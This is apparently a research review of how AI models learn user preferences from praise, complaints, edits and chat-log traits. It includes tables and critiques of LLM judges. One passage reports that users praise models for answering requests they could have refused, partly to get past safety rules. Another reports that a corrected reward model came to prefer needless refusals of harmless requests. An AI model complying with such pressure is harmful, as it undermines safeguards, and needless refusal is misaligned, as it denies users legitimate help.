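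In a test on 20 of these users, replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini raised F1 only from 0.405 to 0.416. More evidence about the user may help more than a stronger model, and some of that evidence may not be in the text. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked and moved the mouse while comparing two answers. These signals raised the accuracy of predicting their choice from 55% to 64%, but the researchers selected the most useful signals using all the data, including the test cases, which tends to inflate the result.

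### Why praise can mislead

A user who writes "Great job!" is clearly expressing approval, but possibly of something the developer doesn't want. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. They read the conversations and saw that users tended to praise the assistant for answering inappropriate requests that it could have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to get round a model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to continue. A system that rewards every praised answer would train the assistant to comply with such requests.

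Praise is also scarce, at 1% of follow-up messages. Counting it misses the many people who got a good answer and left, and the few who praise an answer may not be typical of the rest.

Complaints can mislead for the opposite reason. Users often object when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find these cases and corrected about 572 labels in a set of roughly 186,000. Their 4-billion-parameter reward model was then tested on pairs in which the right response was to refuse. It chose correctly 90.4% of the time when trained with the corrections and 28.5% without them.

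Correcting about 0.3% of the labels turned a reward model that usually opposed justified refusals into one that favoured them. The labelling errors all leaned against refusal and were concentrated in one kind of request. However, the corrections also reduced accuracy on harmless requests that the assistant should have answered, from 97.0% to 72.0%, because the corrected model more often preferred a needless refusal.

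Even sincere satisfaction may be unrelated to whether the assistant did its job. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a test in which three people rated how satisfying 150 conversations were. In each conversation, an AI agent tried to carry out a task for a simulated user. The agents failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the raters found satisfying and in 57.3% of all the conversations. Two language models agreed with the raters nearly as closely as the raters agreed with one another. A model's satisfaction scores can therefore be accurate but useless for finding out whether an agent completed its task, such as changing a flight.

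### Training on what users complained about

Since praise was unreliable, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, either from scratch or using the user's complaint. They then trained two older, smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. For comparison, they also trained models on new answers to randomly chosen requests, and tried a simpler method that encourages answers users praised and discourages those they criticised.

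The table gives the results for WildChat. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short sets of questions, and on 500 longer and more detailed tasks from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training material | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
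| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on short questions but much worse results than using random requests on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with a vague question but may hurt when the user has already spelled out what they want. Mistral showed no gain even on short questions when the complaints came from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

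Peng and colleagues had better results with a different method. They trained a reward model on feedback from many users, then used it to score new answers as the assistant produced them, instead of training the assistant directly on revised answers. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score across six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while an established reward model raised it to 60.4. When they scored a fixed set of answers written in advance, the average rose only to 58.6. Chat logs can evidently contain useful feedback, but the benefit depends on how the developer filters and applies it.

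### Recognising an answer that fixes the problem

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback looks less useful than it is because the judges are poor. To test this on answers with known faults, they took 500 difficult requests, mainly about programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash made four flawed versions of each answer by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing some of the logic. For example, it could turn a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account.

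Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a brief, casual complaint explaining how to fix each error. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every flawed answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions, this time without seeing the complaint. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

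| Complaints and revising model | Fixed with the complaint | Fixed without it | Judge preferred the revision that used the complaint | Same, when only that revision fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, large | 95.6% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Synthetic, small | 77.9% | 42.7% | 51.2% | 80.9% of 574 |
| Real, large | 89% | 70% | 32.5% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real, small | 53% | 26% | 35.0% | 54.0% of 274 |

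The complaint helped both models in both settings. (For the small model on synthetic data, the paper's tables give 80.8% and 49.2% instead, still a gain of more than 30 points.) Vaguer complaints helped less. Pointing out the problem without giving the solution raised the fix rate by about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10.

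The judge's overall preferences don't prove that it made mistakes, because where both revisions fixed the problem, the one written without the complaint might have been better. The last column therefore includes only cases in which the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not. On synthetic data, the judge failed to choose the large model's only working revision in 45.4% of these cases. It preferred the faulty one in 39.0% and called a tie in 6.3%.

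The judge usually detected these errors when nothing else had changed, preferring the original answer to its flawed copy 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error. It made mistakes when the two revisions also differed in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models revising without a complaint changed tone, length and formatting more, and they conclude that the judge gave these changes too much weight.

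A second explanation is that a judge misses the same errors as the models it judges. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the correct one 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without help, but 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with a complaint. This fits the explanation, though some errors may be harder for any model to notice. In a preliminary test with about 400 flawed answers and a third revising model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the only working revision 95.2% of the time, so its failures depend a great deal on whose answers it compares.

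### Is the feedback noisy, or is the judge wrong?

Liu and colleagues had taken a less favourable view of feedback, partly because of a similar comparison. They used a reward model to compare answers GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch with answers it wrote using the user's complaint. When the reward model was given the complaint, the answers that used it won only 48% of comparisons on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44% on WildChat. When it wasn't, they won 19% and 9%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results to the model judging the answers.

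The synthetic test is good evidence that judges can undervalue a successful correction. It can't show that real feedback is reliable, because every synthetic complaint was correct by design. Real users may be mistaken, change their minds or object to a justified refusal. A biased judge also doesn't easily explain the training results above. The same judge scored both benchmarks, so a general bias against feedback should have lowered both scores, but models trained with complaints did better on one and worse on the other.

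The experiment on real complaints could be more informative, but it depends on knowing which revisions fixed the problem. A human annotator checked samples of Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments about which ones did. The annotator and the model agreed strongly on synthetic data (kappa 0.81) but much less on real data (kappa 0.24, from 63 usable cases). If each judged that about three-quarters of the revisions fixed the problem, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 71% of the time, compared with 62.5% by chance.

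This weakens the 34% and 54% figures considerably, because the automatic check also selected the cases behind them. Suppose both revisions really fix the problem in 75 of 100 pairs, and only the revision that used the complaint fixes it in another 10. A check that misses 15% of successful fixes, and makes no other errors, would select about 9 of those 10 pairs, but also about 10 of the 75 in which both revisions worked (75 × 0.85 × 0.15). The judge could then prefer either revision in more than half of the selected pairs without making a mistake.

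The large model's results look consistent with this kind of problem. On synthetic data, narrowing the comparison to cases with only one working revision doubled the rate at which the judge chose it, from 27.2% to 54.6%. On real data, the same step raised the rate only from 32.5% to 34.0%. Either the judge's choices hardly depended on whether a real complaint had been resolved, or the check did little to separate resolved complaints from unresolved ones. The small model's rate rose more, from 35.0% to 54.0%, so the check probably wasn't selecting at random.

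Both sides may be partly right. The synthetic test shows that a judge can reject a good correction, while the complaints about justified refusals show that feedback can be misleading. How much each problem contributes in real conversations is unknown. To find out, people would have to compare the revisions themselves, preferably the users who complained, since they would at least know what they had meant. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small comparison with human annotators and found it very difficult because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects.

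### One person's wish or everyone's problem

Before running the experiment on real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that reflected one person's taste or circumstances. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether addressing each complaint would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and kept the 47.9% classified as meeting that test.

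An annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions, approving 86.1% and rejecting 7.3%, but lacked the knowledge to assess the rest. The real error rate could be higher, because the annotator saw the model's verdict and reasoning first and may have been inclined to accept them.

If a developer mistakes a personal preference for a general fault, the training label marks the vegan recipe as better than the original, and the assistant becomes a little more likely to leave out the cheese for everyone. Opposite preferences may cancel out. But if people who want shorter answers complain more readily than people who want longer ones, the labels will favour shorter answers.

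The reverse mistake is to treat a report of an error as a personal preference. Suppose a user points out that an answer about buying a house used last year's tax rates. The system might add "wants current tax rates" to that user's profile. It would then give that user the right rates but still give the old ones to everyone else who asks the same question.

Readers often can't tell from a single message which kind of complaint it is. The instructions for Gemini 3 Flash gave "Make it shorter" as an example of a personal wish, which is reasonable if the user is responding to a full explanation of mortgages. But if the assistant had answered a yes-or-no question with eight paragraphs, almost anyone would have wanted a shorter answer. A complaint can also contain both kinds of information. When the customer in Leeds objects to an explanation of American mortgages, their location is personal, but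 the assistant's habit of assuming that everyone is American affects many other people.

Comparing complaints from different users about similar answers would help to separate personal taste from real faults. Peng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of training data, reward models did better on a general benchmark when the feedback came from ten times as many people. One plausible reason is that individual tastes partly cancel out across a larger group, while complaints about real faults accumulate. That helps developers improve the assistant for everyone, but it averages out the differences that personalisation depends on.

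The experiment on real complaints can't fill that gap, because it excluded personal wishes. Its results concern faults that a judge could in principle find by reading the answer carefully. Even a careful judge can't tell that the person asking for a pasta recipe is vegan, so it has no reason to prefer a vegan recipe unless it also sees their complaint or profile.

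## Inferring the reason behind a user's edit

Many people who use a writing assistant fix the draft themselves instead of telling the assistant what to change, as in "Shorter, please". Their edit shows which words they wanted but not why they wanted them, and the assistant needs the reason to write the next draft differently.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an assistant that guesses the reason. They call the general set-up PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. CIPHER doesn't retrain the language model. It keeps a list of past documents, each with a phrase describing what the user seemed to want, and handles each new document in five steps:

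1. The system finds the past documents most similar to the new one and retrieves their phrases. Gao and colleagues tried retrieving one phrase and five.
2. If there are several phrases, a language model merges them into one.
3. The assistant writes a draft, with the resulting phrase in its instructions.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone. The system counts the tokens (words or parts of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced.
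5. If the count exceeds a threshold, a language model compares the two versions and writes a new phrase that explains the edit. Otherwise, the system reuses the phrase from step 3. Either way, it adds the phrase to the list.

The model in step 5 is a preference judge, and its instructions encourage overgeneralisation by requiring it to infer the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting" from a single edit. The instructions for step 2 then describe all the retrieved phrases as preferences "successfully being used", although the assistant may never have tried some of them.

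### One edit, three explanations

Suppose the assistant drafts this email to a user's solicitor: "Hi Priya! Hope you had a lovely weekend. Just checking whether you've had a chance to look at the survey. No rush, but it would be great to hear by Friday!" The user changes it to "Dear Ms Shah, Please could you send me your comments on the survey by Friday." The user may have wanted a shorter email, a more formal one, or one suited to a professional they barely know, and each reason would change later emails differently.

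| What the judge infers | Later email to a sister about Christmas | Later email to the solicitor about a boundary dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Length: "prefers short emails" | Friendly, but leaves out the train times | Leaves out most of the dispute |
| Tone: "prefers a formal tone" | "Dear Hannah, I should be grateful if you would confirm your arrival" | Formal, with a full account |
| Audience: "skips small talk with professionals" | Chatty, with all the details | No small talk, with a full account |

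One revision can also contain several edits with different intentions, as Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) point out in *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on why people revise texts.

Some edits have nothing to do with style. The user might change "Friday" to "Thursday" because the solicitor has just phoned. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical appointments. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the AI system's inputs didn't support. The clinician may have known something that wasn't in the recording. A judge that explains every edit as a matter of style will misinterpret such changes.

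CIPHER partly guards against confusing tone with audience, because it reuses a phrase only for similar documents. A taste for formality inferred from the email to the solicitor need not affect the email to the sister. But this works only if the system correctly identifies which documents are alike. In Gao and colleagues' test on emails, only about 26% of the retrieved documents were of the same type as the new one, roughly what random selection among four types would give. For summaries, it was 66% to 82%.

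### Fewer edits without better inferences

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on writing summaries and emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 served as the assistant, the judge and the user. The simulated user had a fixed written preference for each of five types of document to summarise and four types of notes to turn into emails. For Wikipedia pages, for example, the preference was for brief summaries in bullet points. The assistant wasn't told which type it was handling. In each round, the simulated user checked the draft against its preference and edited it only if it didn't match.

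The table gives averages over three runs. An inferred preference counts as a match if its wording is closer to the true preference for that type of document than to the preferences for the other types. Guessing would match 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails. BERT and MPNet are models for measuring how similar documents are.

| Method | Summaries: tokens edited | Summaries: matches | Emails: tokens edited | Emails: matches |
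|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One preference for all documents, updated each round | 57,915 | 23.3% | 26,852 | 24.3% |
| CIPHER, one phrase, BERT | 37,637 | 56.5% | 12,634 | 48.7% |
| CIPHER, five phrases, BERT | 35,811 | 47.8% | 8,391 | 36.3% |
| CIPHER, one phrase, MPNet | 33,926 | 52.0% | 10,781 | 43.5% |
| CIPHER, five phrases, MPNet | 32,974 | 47.8% | 10,058 | 46.7% |
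| Assistant told the true preference | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

At its best, CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Overgeneralising by applying one preference to every document made summaries worse than learning no preferences.

The inferences were much less impressive than the savings. An inferred preference counted as a match if it was merely closer to the right one than to three or four others, yet even the best version achieved this in little more than half of the rounds. Gao and colleagues examined failures on summaries and found that the most common cause was that the judge misinterpreted the edit. For instance, it often missed that the user wanted a story told in the second person. Merging could then make a phrase vaguer, and some phrases included things the user had never wanted. By round 199, the inferred preference for film reviews had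 become "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity", though the true preference did not include whimsy.

For emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits also had the fewest matches. With only three runs this could be chance, but a later test produced a more extreme case. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) reran CIPHER on the same tasks and told it the type of each document. With one retrieved phrase, only 7% of the email preferences it inferred matched, but the average edit fell from 30.5 tokens without learning to 13.6. The emails barely improved. On a scale from −2 to 2 for how well they reflected the true preferences, they scored 0.94, compared with 0.89 without learning and 1.51 when the assistant knew them.

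A fall in editing is poor evidence that the system has understood the user. Editing may fall because shorter drafts contain fewer tokens to change. Gao and colleagues report that editing relative to length fell notably for only one version of CIPHER on emails, and it wasn't the one with the fewest edits overall. Editing may also fall because the simulated user accepts or rejects each draft as a whole, so a draft that is only partly right may need no edits.

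### When an unedited draft counts as approval

In step 5, when the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores another copy of the phrase it just used. Gao and colleagues explain that a model asked to account for a missing edit would wrongly infer that the user has no preference. The rule makes sense in their simulation, where the user leaves a draft alone only after judging it suitable.

Real people also leave drafts alone because they are in a hurry or don't care enough to change them. Given its algorithm, CIPHER would count these cases as confirmation too, although Gao and colleagues didn't test this. If the threshold is above zero, it may also count a draft as confirmation when the user only deletes a few exclamation marks.

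Suppose the judge wrongly infers "prefers short emails" from the message to the solicitor, and the user then accepts four short drafts. The list now contains five copies of the phrase, all based on one misread edit. If the user then rewrites a draft at length, the judge may infer the opposite, but at least four of the five phrases retrieved for the next similar email will still be "prefers short emails". The merging instructions specify the "most represented" preferences, so the error is likely to survive the correction, and it could last much longer in a system that keeps its records for months.

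People do let unsuitable drafts pass. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked people to adapt AI-written summaries for children watching television or for busy managers. Of the 46 people left after the researchers excluded those who had finished implausibly fast, 16 had made no changes to the first summary, which the AI had written for no particular audience. Gröner and Chiou took this as a sign of low effort and excluded them too, though some may have thought the summary good enough. The other 30 rated how suitable each summary was before editing it. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.37 with how closely the edited version resembled the original, so light editing was a weak sign of approval.

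A language model can also wrongly infer that a user likes whatever they left unchanged in an edit. One participant was asked to make a summary of NotebookLM, Google's research tool, exciting and fun for children. The participant shortened it, mainly by removing dates and details about who used the tool. From this edit, GPT-4o inferred eleven preferences, including a factual tone and a lack of imagery. The original had no imagery to remove, but GPT-4o had been instructed to consider what the user had not changed as well.

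### Checking an explanation against other examples

If one edit fits several explanations, other texts by the same person may rule some of them out. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' PREDICT method splits an inferred preference into parts, such as "short" and "formal". A language model then scores each part against other texts by the user, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). The system drops any part whose average score is below 0.25 if it has checked at least two texts.

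For example, a long, chatty email to the user's sister might score −2 for "short", and a brief note to a bank +1. The average is −0.5, so the check removes "short". If the user had written only to banks and solicitors, the check could not distinguish a general preference for formality from a habit of writing formally to professionals. It may also remove real preferences that rarely apply, since one mild confirmation (+1) and four neutral scores (0) average only 0.2.

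The check helped a little, adding 5.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for emails on a scale where 0 is the result with no preferences and 100 is the result with the true ones. The full PREDICT method scored 41 points higher than CIPHER, but a version without its new steps was already about 31 points ahead. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe that version as conceptually equivalent to CIPHER with different prompts. The wording of the judge's instructions apparently mattered more than the check did.

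The assistant may not need a stated reason. When it saw the user's earlier texts but no inferred preferences, its emails were about as good as PREDICT's and its summaries were better. Combining the texts with inferred preferences worked best. The same researchers found this again with a revised method in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), where adding inferred preferences to the earlier texts improved results by up to 9%.

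In these tests, the simulated user wrote each text from scratch instead of editing the assistant's draft, because a draft influences the person who edits it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues demonstrate this with an article about hot dogs. The assistant had wrongly inferred that the user liked a question-and-answer format, so it summarised the article that way. The simulated user, whose actual preference was for a style suited to young children, simplified the words but kept the questions. It used no questions when it wrote its own summary. If PREDICT checked "likes questions and answers" against the edited version, the format the assistant had introduced would count as evidence for the mistaken preference. CIPHER learns only from edited drafts, so adding such a check to it could reinforce some of its errors.

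### Edits as examples, preferences or costs

Developers can also train a model on the edits directly, without inferring the reasons behind them. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (January 2026). The model can learn to reproduce the edited text, to favour the edited text over the draft, or to write drafts that need little editing.

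According to their theory, examples work best when the drafts are already close to ideal or users usually edit them until they are. If users stop editing partway, the model learns to write partly improved drafts, and more data won't fix that. With preferences, edits need only tend to improve the draft, but the data must cover the kinds of answers the model needs to compare. Costs are the best choice when the data meets neither method's conditions, as long as the amount of editing is easy to predict and the original drafts include enough good answers.

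Misra and colleagues tested examples and preferences, but not costs, which were too difficult to implement. They used Gao and colleagues' tasks with two kinds of simulated user. Thorough users applied all their preferences in every edit, while partial users applied a random selection. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained model's drafts, as a proportion of the drafts' length, so lower is better.

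| Training | Summaries, thorough users' edits | Summaries, partial users' edits | Emails, thorough users' edits | Emails, partial users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Examples and preferences together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, examples helped greatly with summaries when users edited thoroughly, but hardly helped when they didn't. For emails, preferences worked equally well with both kinds of user, but they made summaries worse when the edits were thorough. Using examples and preferences together worked by far the best for summaries.

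The theoretical results for examples and preferences assume that the direction of an edit reflects quality. Under this assumption, if an ideal assistant would be equally likely to write either of two drafts, users should change the first into the second as often as the reverse. Real editing probably violates this assumption, because deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one. Gröner and Chiou found that people often cut sentences without rephrasing anything. A model trained on such edits would learn that shorter is better even where users had no such preference.

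### What a simulated editor can't show

In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 edited drafts to match a written description of a preference, then tried to infer that description from the edits. This tests whether a model can recover a description from edits that follow it, but not whether a real person's edits follow any fixed description, or how often people accept a draft out of haste. The researchers also ran a small test with three human editors, but told them which preference to apply.

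Gröner and Chiou compared simulated and real editors more directly. When GPT-4o played the user, inferring preferences reduced editing after one example but brought no further improvement after that. With people, one method brought no significant improvement. The other did, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to just delete sentences. It also loaded more slowly, which may have driven away the more careful participants. The simulated editors' texts for children averaged 157 tokens, while the human editors' averaged 88. The study shows that a method can work on a simulated editor without clearly helping people. It was small and used simplified methods and an older model, so it doesn't show that current systems would fail.

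A simulated user also can't ask for anything that its written preferences leave out. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, asked models to predict the next change that real ChatGPT users would request. The best model, gpt-6.1-sol, included the actual request among its five guesses in 47% of cases. It succeeded in 57% of cases when the request relied only on what was already in the conversation, but in 18% when the request introduced something new. One user had asked for help with an email requesting a training session, then wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting. The assistant could not have learned about the meeting from a record of that user's earlier edits.

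## Extracting lasting traits from real conversations

An assistant with a memory can draw on everything a user has typed, whereas an edit is evidence about only one document. The assistant turns past conversations into statements such as "is a Java developer", then applies them to requests on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues define a trait as a stable, long-term statement about the user that doesn't depend on context. They had the same three annotators judge every item at all three stages between a conversation and a personalised answer.

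| Stage | What the annotators decided | Items | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting traits | Does this trait make sense, given the conversation? | 1,983 traits of 77 users | 5,949 |
| Choosing traits | Should this trait affect the answer to this new request? | 3,973 pairs of a trait and a request | 11,919 |
| Writing the answer | Given this trait, is the personalised answer better than the generic one? | 367 ratings of 80 pairs of answers | 1,101 |

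The real conversations came from WildChat, which doesn't identify its users. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated all conversations from one IP address as one person's, so two flatmates sharing a connection would count as one user with both sets of interests. They kept English-speaking users with at least three conversations and more than 15 messages, and removed accounts that looked automated. In the first stage, 47 of the 77 users were real, and the other 30 came from three collections of synthetic conversations.

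### What models mistake for a trait

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, extracted traits from each user's conversations and gave each trait a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues dropped the traits with the lowest confidence and merged near-duplicates. The annotators then marked each remaining trait as making sense, doubtful or wrong. They found "an additional 22%" of traits from real conversations problematic compared with those from synthetic conversations, which probably means the share was 22 percentage points higher.

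Real users' traits are harder to infer partly because users reveal them in passing. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction on 2,500 WildChat conversations with human-verified lists of facts and preferences. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of those that users had stated directly, but only 0.3% of those they had implied. DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, found 54% of the stated ones and 47% of the implied ones.

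Annotators had marked 1,225 traits as doubtful or wrong, and Zhang and colleagues sorted these by type of error. The table's examples of missing evidence and of a trait tied to one task are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | "Is learning French", from one translation request |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | "Has two children", from a chat that mentions only a family holiday |
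| Task content mistaken for a fact about the user | 16.1% | "Has five years of marketing experience", from a fictional cover letter |
| Trait tied to one task | 6.0% | "Wants the second paragraph shortened" |
| Other | 3.7% | – |

The shares are rough because they rest on GPT-5.4's guesses about why the annotators had objected to each trait, which it then sorted into categories. Its instructions described overgeneralisation as one of two "especially important" categories, which may have inflated that share. The model also received only an excerpt of the conversation, so some of the missing evidence may have been elsewhere in the user's history.

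*Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (Language Interaction Lab, 2026), the researchers' own summary of the study, describes overgeneralisation and task confusion as barely existing in synthetic data. The paper itself doesn't establish this, because its published error shares cover all 1,225 traits together, including the 357 from synthetic conversations.

When task content is stored as a fact about the user, the error can be especially hard to detect later because the stored sentence doesn't show where it came from. "Has five years of marketing experience" looks the same in a profile whether the user has worked in marketing or was writing a short story about someone who had. Xiao and colleagues tested whether seven models kept fiction apart from fact, for instance by leaving out details from an earlier role-play when helping with a CV. The models succeeded in 26% to 84% of cases. GPT-4.1-mini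 scored lowest, and adding any of seven memory systems lowered its score to between 14% and 22%.

### Storing more, or storing less

The error rate depends partly on how developers instruct the model. Llama was told to "be exhaustive" and encouraged to infer traits that the user had only implied. A more cautious extractor would make fewer mistakes but miss more traits.

Xiao and colleagues found this trade-off among newer models. Of the traits Qwen3-Max extracted, 81% matched the verified list, but it found only 62% of the traits on that list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 84% of them, but a smaller share of what it extracted matched the list. A memory system called EverMemOS found 93%, but only 5% of what it stored was on the list. Some of the other 95% may have been true but too trivial for the list, though an assistant would still have to search through it all.

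ChatGPT's memories look more reliable than the traits Llama extracted. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from 80 users who had donated their ChatGPT data. The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. GPT-4o compared each memory with what the user had written and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with about 94%. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after someone asked for similar bands.

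However, a memory can be faithful to a conversation without describing a lasting trait. One memory recorded a change the user had made to the Senate's powers in a model of a political system. GPT-4o rated it as directly stated, and it was accurate, but it would be of little use once the user had finished the project. Faithfulness ratings therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT overgeneralises, and they aren't directly comparable with the annotators' judgements of Llama's traits.

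### Checking a trait before storing it

A system can check each trait against the conversation before saving it. Zhang and colleagues first asked language models to do this using the instructions the annotators had received. They then added a description of common errors to the instructions, such as generalising from a single request. Finally, they trained RoBERTa, a small and much older language model, on the annotators' labels.

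The table shows how well the checkers identified problematic traits. The paper doesn't report the share of sound traits flagged by mistake, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures. Those figures also imply that about 35% of the test traits were problematic.

| Checker | Problematic traits caught | Sound traits flagged by mistake | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every trait | 100% | 100% | 0.52 |
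| GPT-5.4, annotators' instructions | 48% | 22% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4, with common errors described | 97% | 62% | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, annotators' instructions | 58% | 28% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with common errors described | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa, trained on human labels | 93% | 35% | 0.73 |

Given the annotators' instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude scored about the same as a checker that flagged everything. When the instructions described the errors, both models became much stricter and rejected most of the sound traits as well. The trained checker caught as many problematic traits as Claude did with the stricter instructions, but wrongly flagged far fewer sound ones. It probably learned these annotators' threshold for calling a trait problematic, which a written description of errors doesn't specify.

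Zhang and colleagues then let the extraction model revise or remove the traits RoBERTa had flagged. In a small test on 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

That is a large improvement, but the revisions may explain little of it. If 58% of the traits are sound and RoBERTa makes errors at the rates in the table, deleting everything it flags would leave a list that is about 92% sound, but would remove about a third of the sound traits. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure usefulness. An annotator would presumably accept "once asked for a French translation", but an assistant could do little with it.

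### Choosing the traits that matter

Even a correct trait is irrelevant to most requests. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* gives the example of an assistant that suggests a computer-themed holiday because the user once mentioned being a software developer. A trait in the model's context can influence the answer even when it has nothing to do with the request.

For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues took 41 requests from LIMA, a collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, and paired each with the traits of four WildChat users. They used Llama to remove combinations in which fewer than two traits looked relevant. The annotators and five models then decided whether each trait should affect the answer. Each annotator selected about 20% of the traits, while the models selected 40% to 60%.

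The published scores imply that about 18% of the traits in the test set were relevant by the annotators' majority vote. Rejecting every trait would therefore have been right about 82% of the time, but would have prevented any personalisation. The five models were right only 53% to 72% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, found 84% of the relevant traits, but only 37% of the traits it selected were relevant.

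Simpler methods did worse than Claude, which had an F1 of 0.52. Searching for traits that shared words with the request scored 0.24, and searching for traits close to it in meaning scored 0.38. Similarity is a poor guide because a relevant trait may have no obvious connection to the topic. For instance, a user's job as a nurse could change how an assistant explains a mortgage, if their income depends on night shifts.

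The models may select too many traits partly because of how the question was worded. The instructions were to answer yes if the trait would change the response "in ANY way", even through tone or choice of examples, and no only if it would have no effect. Taken literally, this includes many loosely related traits. For example, when a user whose traits included being creative asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, Qwen3-4B, a small model, selected that trait because the answer could mention how composers use modes. The annotators seem to have applied a stricter test, closer to whether the trait ought to change the answer. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that refining the instructions helped only slightly.

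Training helped more. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-4B for matching the annotators' majority vote. The trained model reasoned that the music question called for a basic definition, which the user's creativity shouldn't change. Its precision rose from 27% to 61% and its F1 from 0.42 to 0.64, higher than any of the larger untrained models. But its recall fell from 94% to 67%, so it missed a third of the relevant traits. The test appears to have covered only five requests, too few to show that the model would do as well on others.

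### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

The five models agreed with one another about relevance more than the three human annotators did, with an average kappa of 0.597 compared with 0.426. Between models and annotators, the average was only 0.300. A developer who had only the models' answers might take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

Suppose people consider 20 of 100 traits relevant, and two models both select the same 50, including those 20. The models agree perfectly, so their kappa is 1. But both selected 30 irrelevant traits, and each model's kappa with the people is only 0.40. Agreement between models is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the models make their mistakes independently.

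Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far language models fall short of this. They compared judges' choices between pairs of answers with trusted labels, then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges built from five small open models, ρ was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

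Using stronger models from different companies did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Hossain and colleagues tested general preferences rather than user traits, so the exact figures may not apply to traits.

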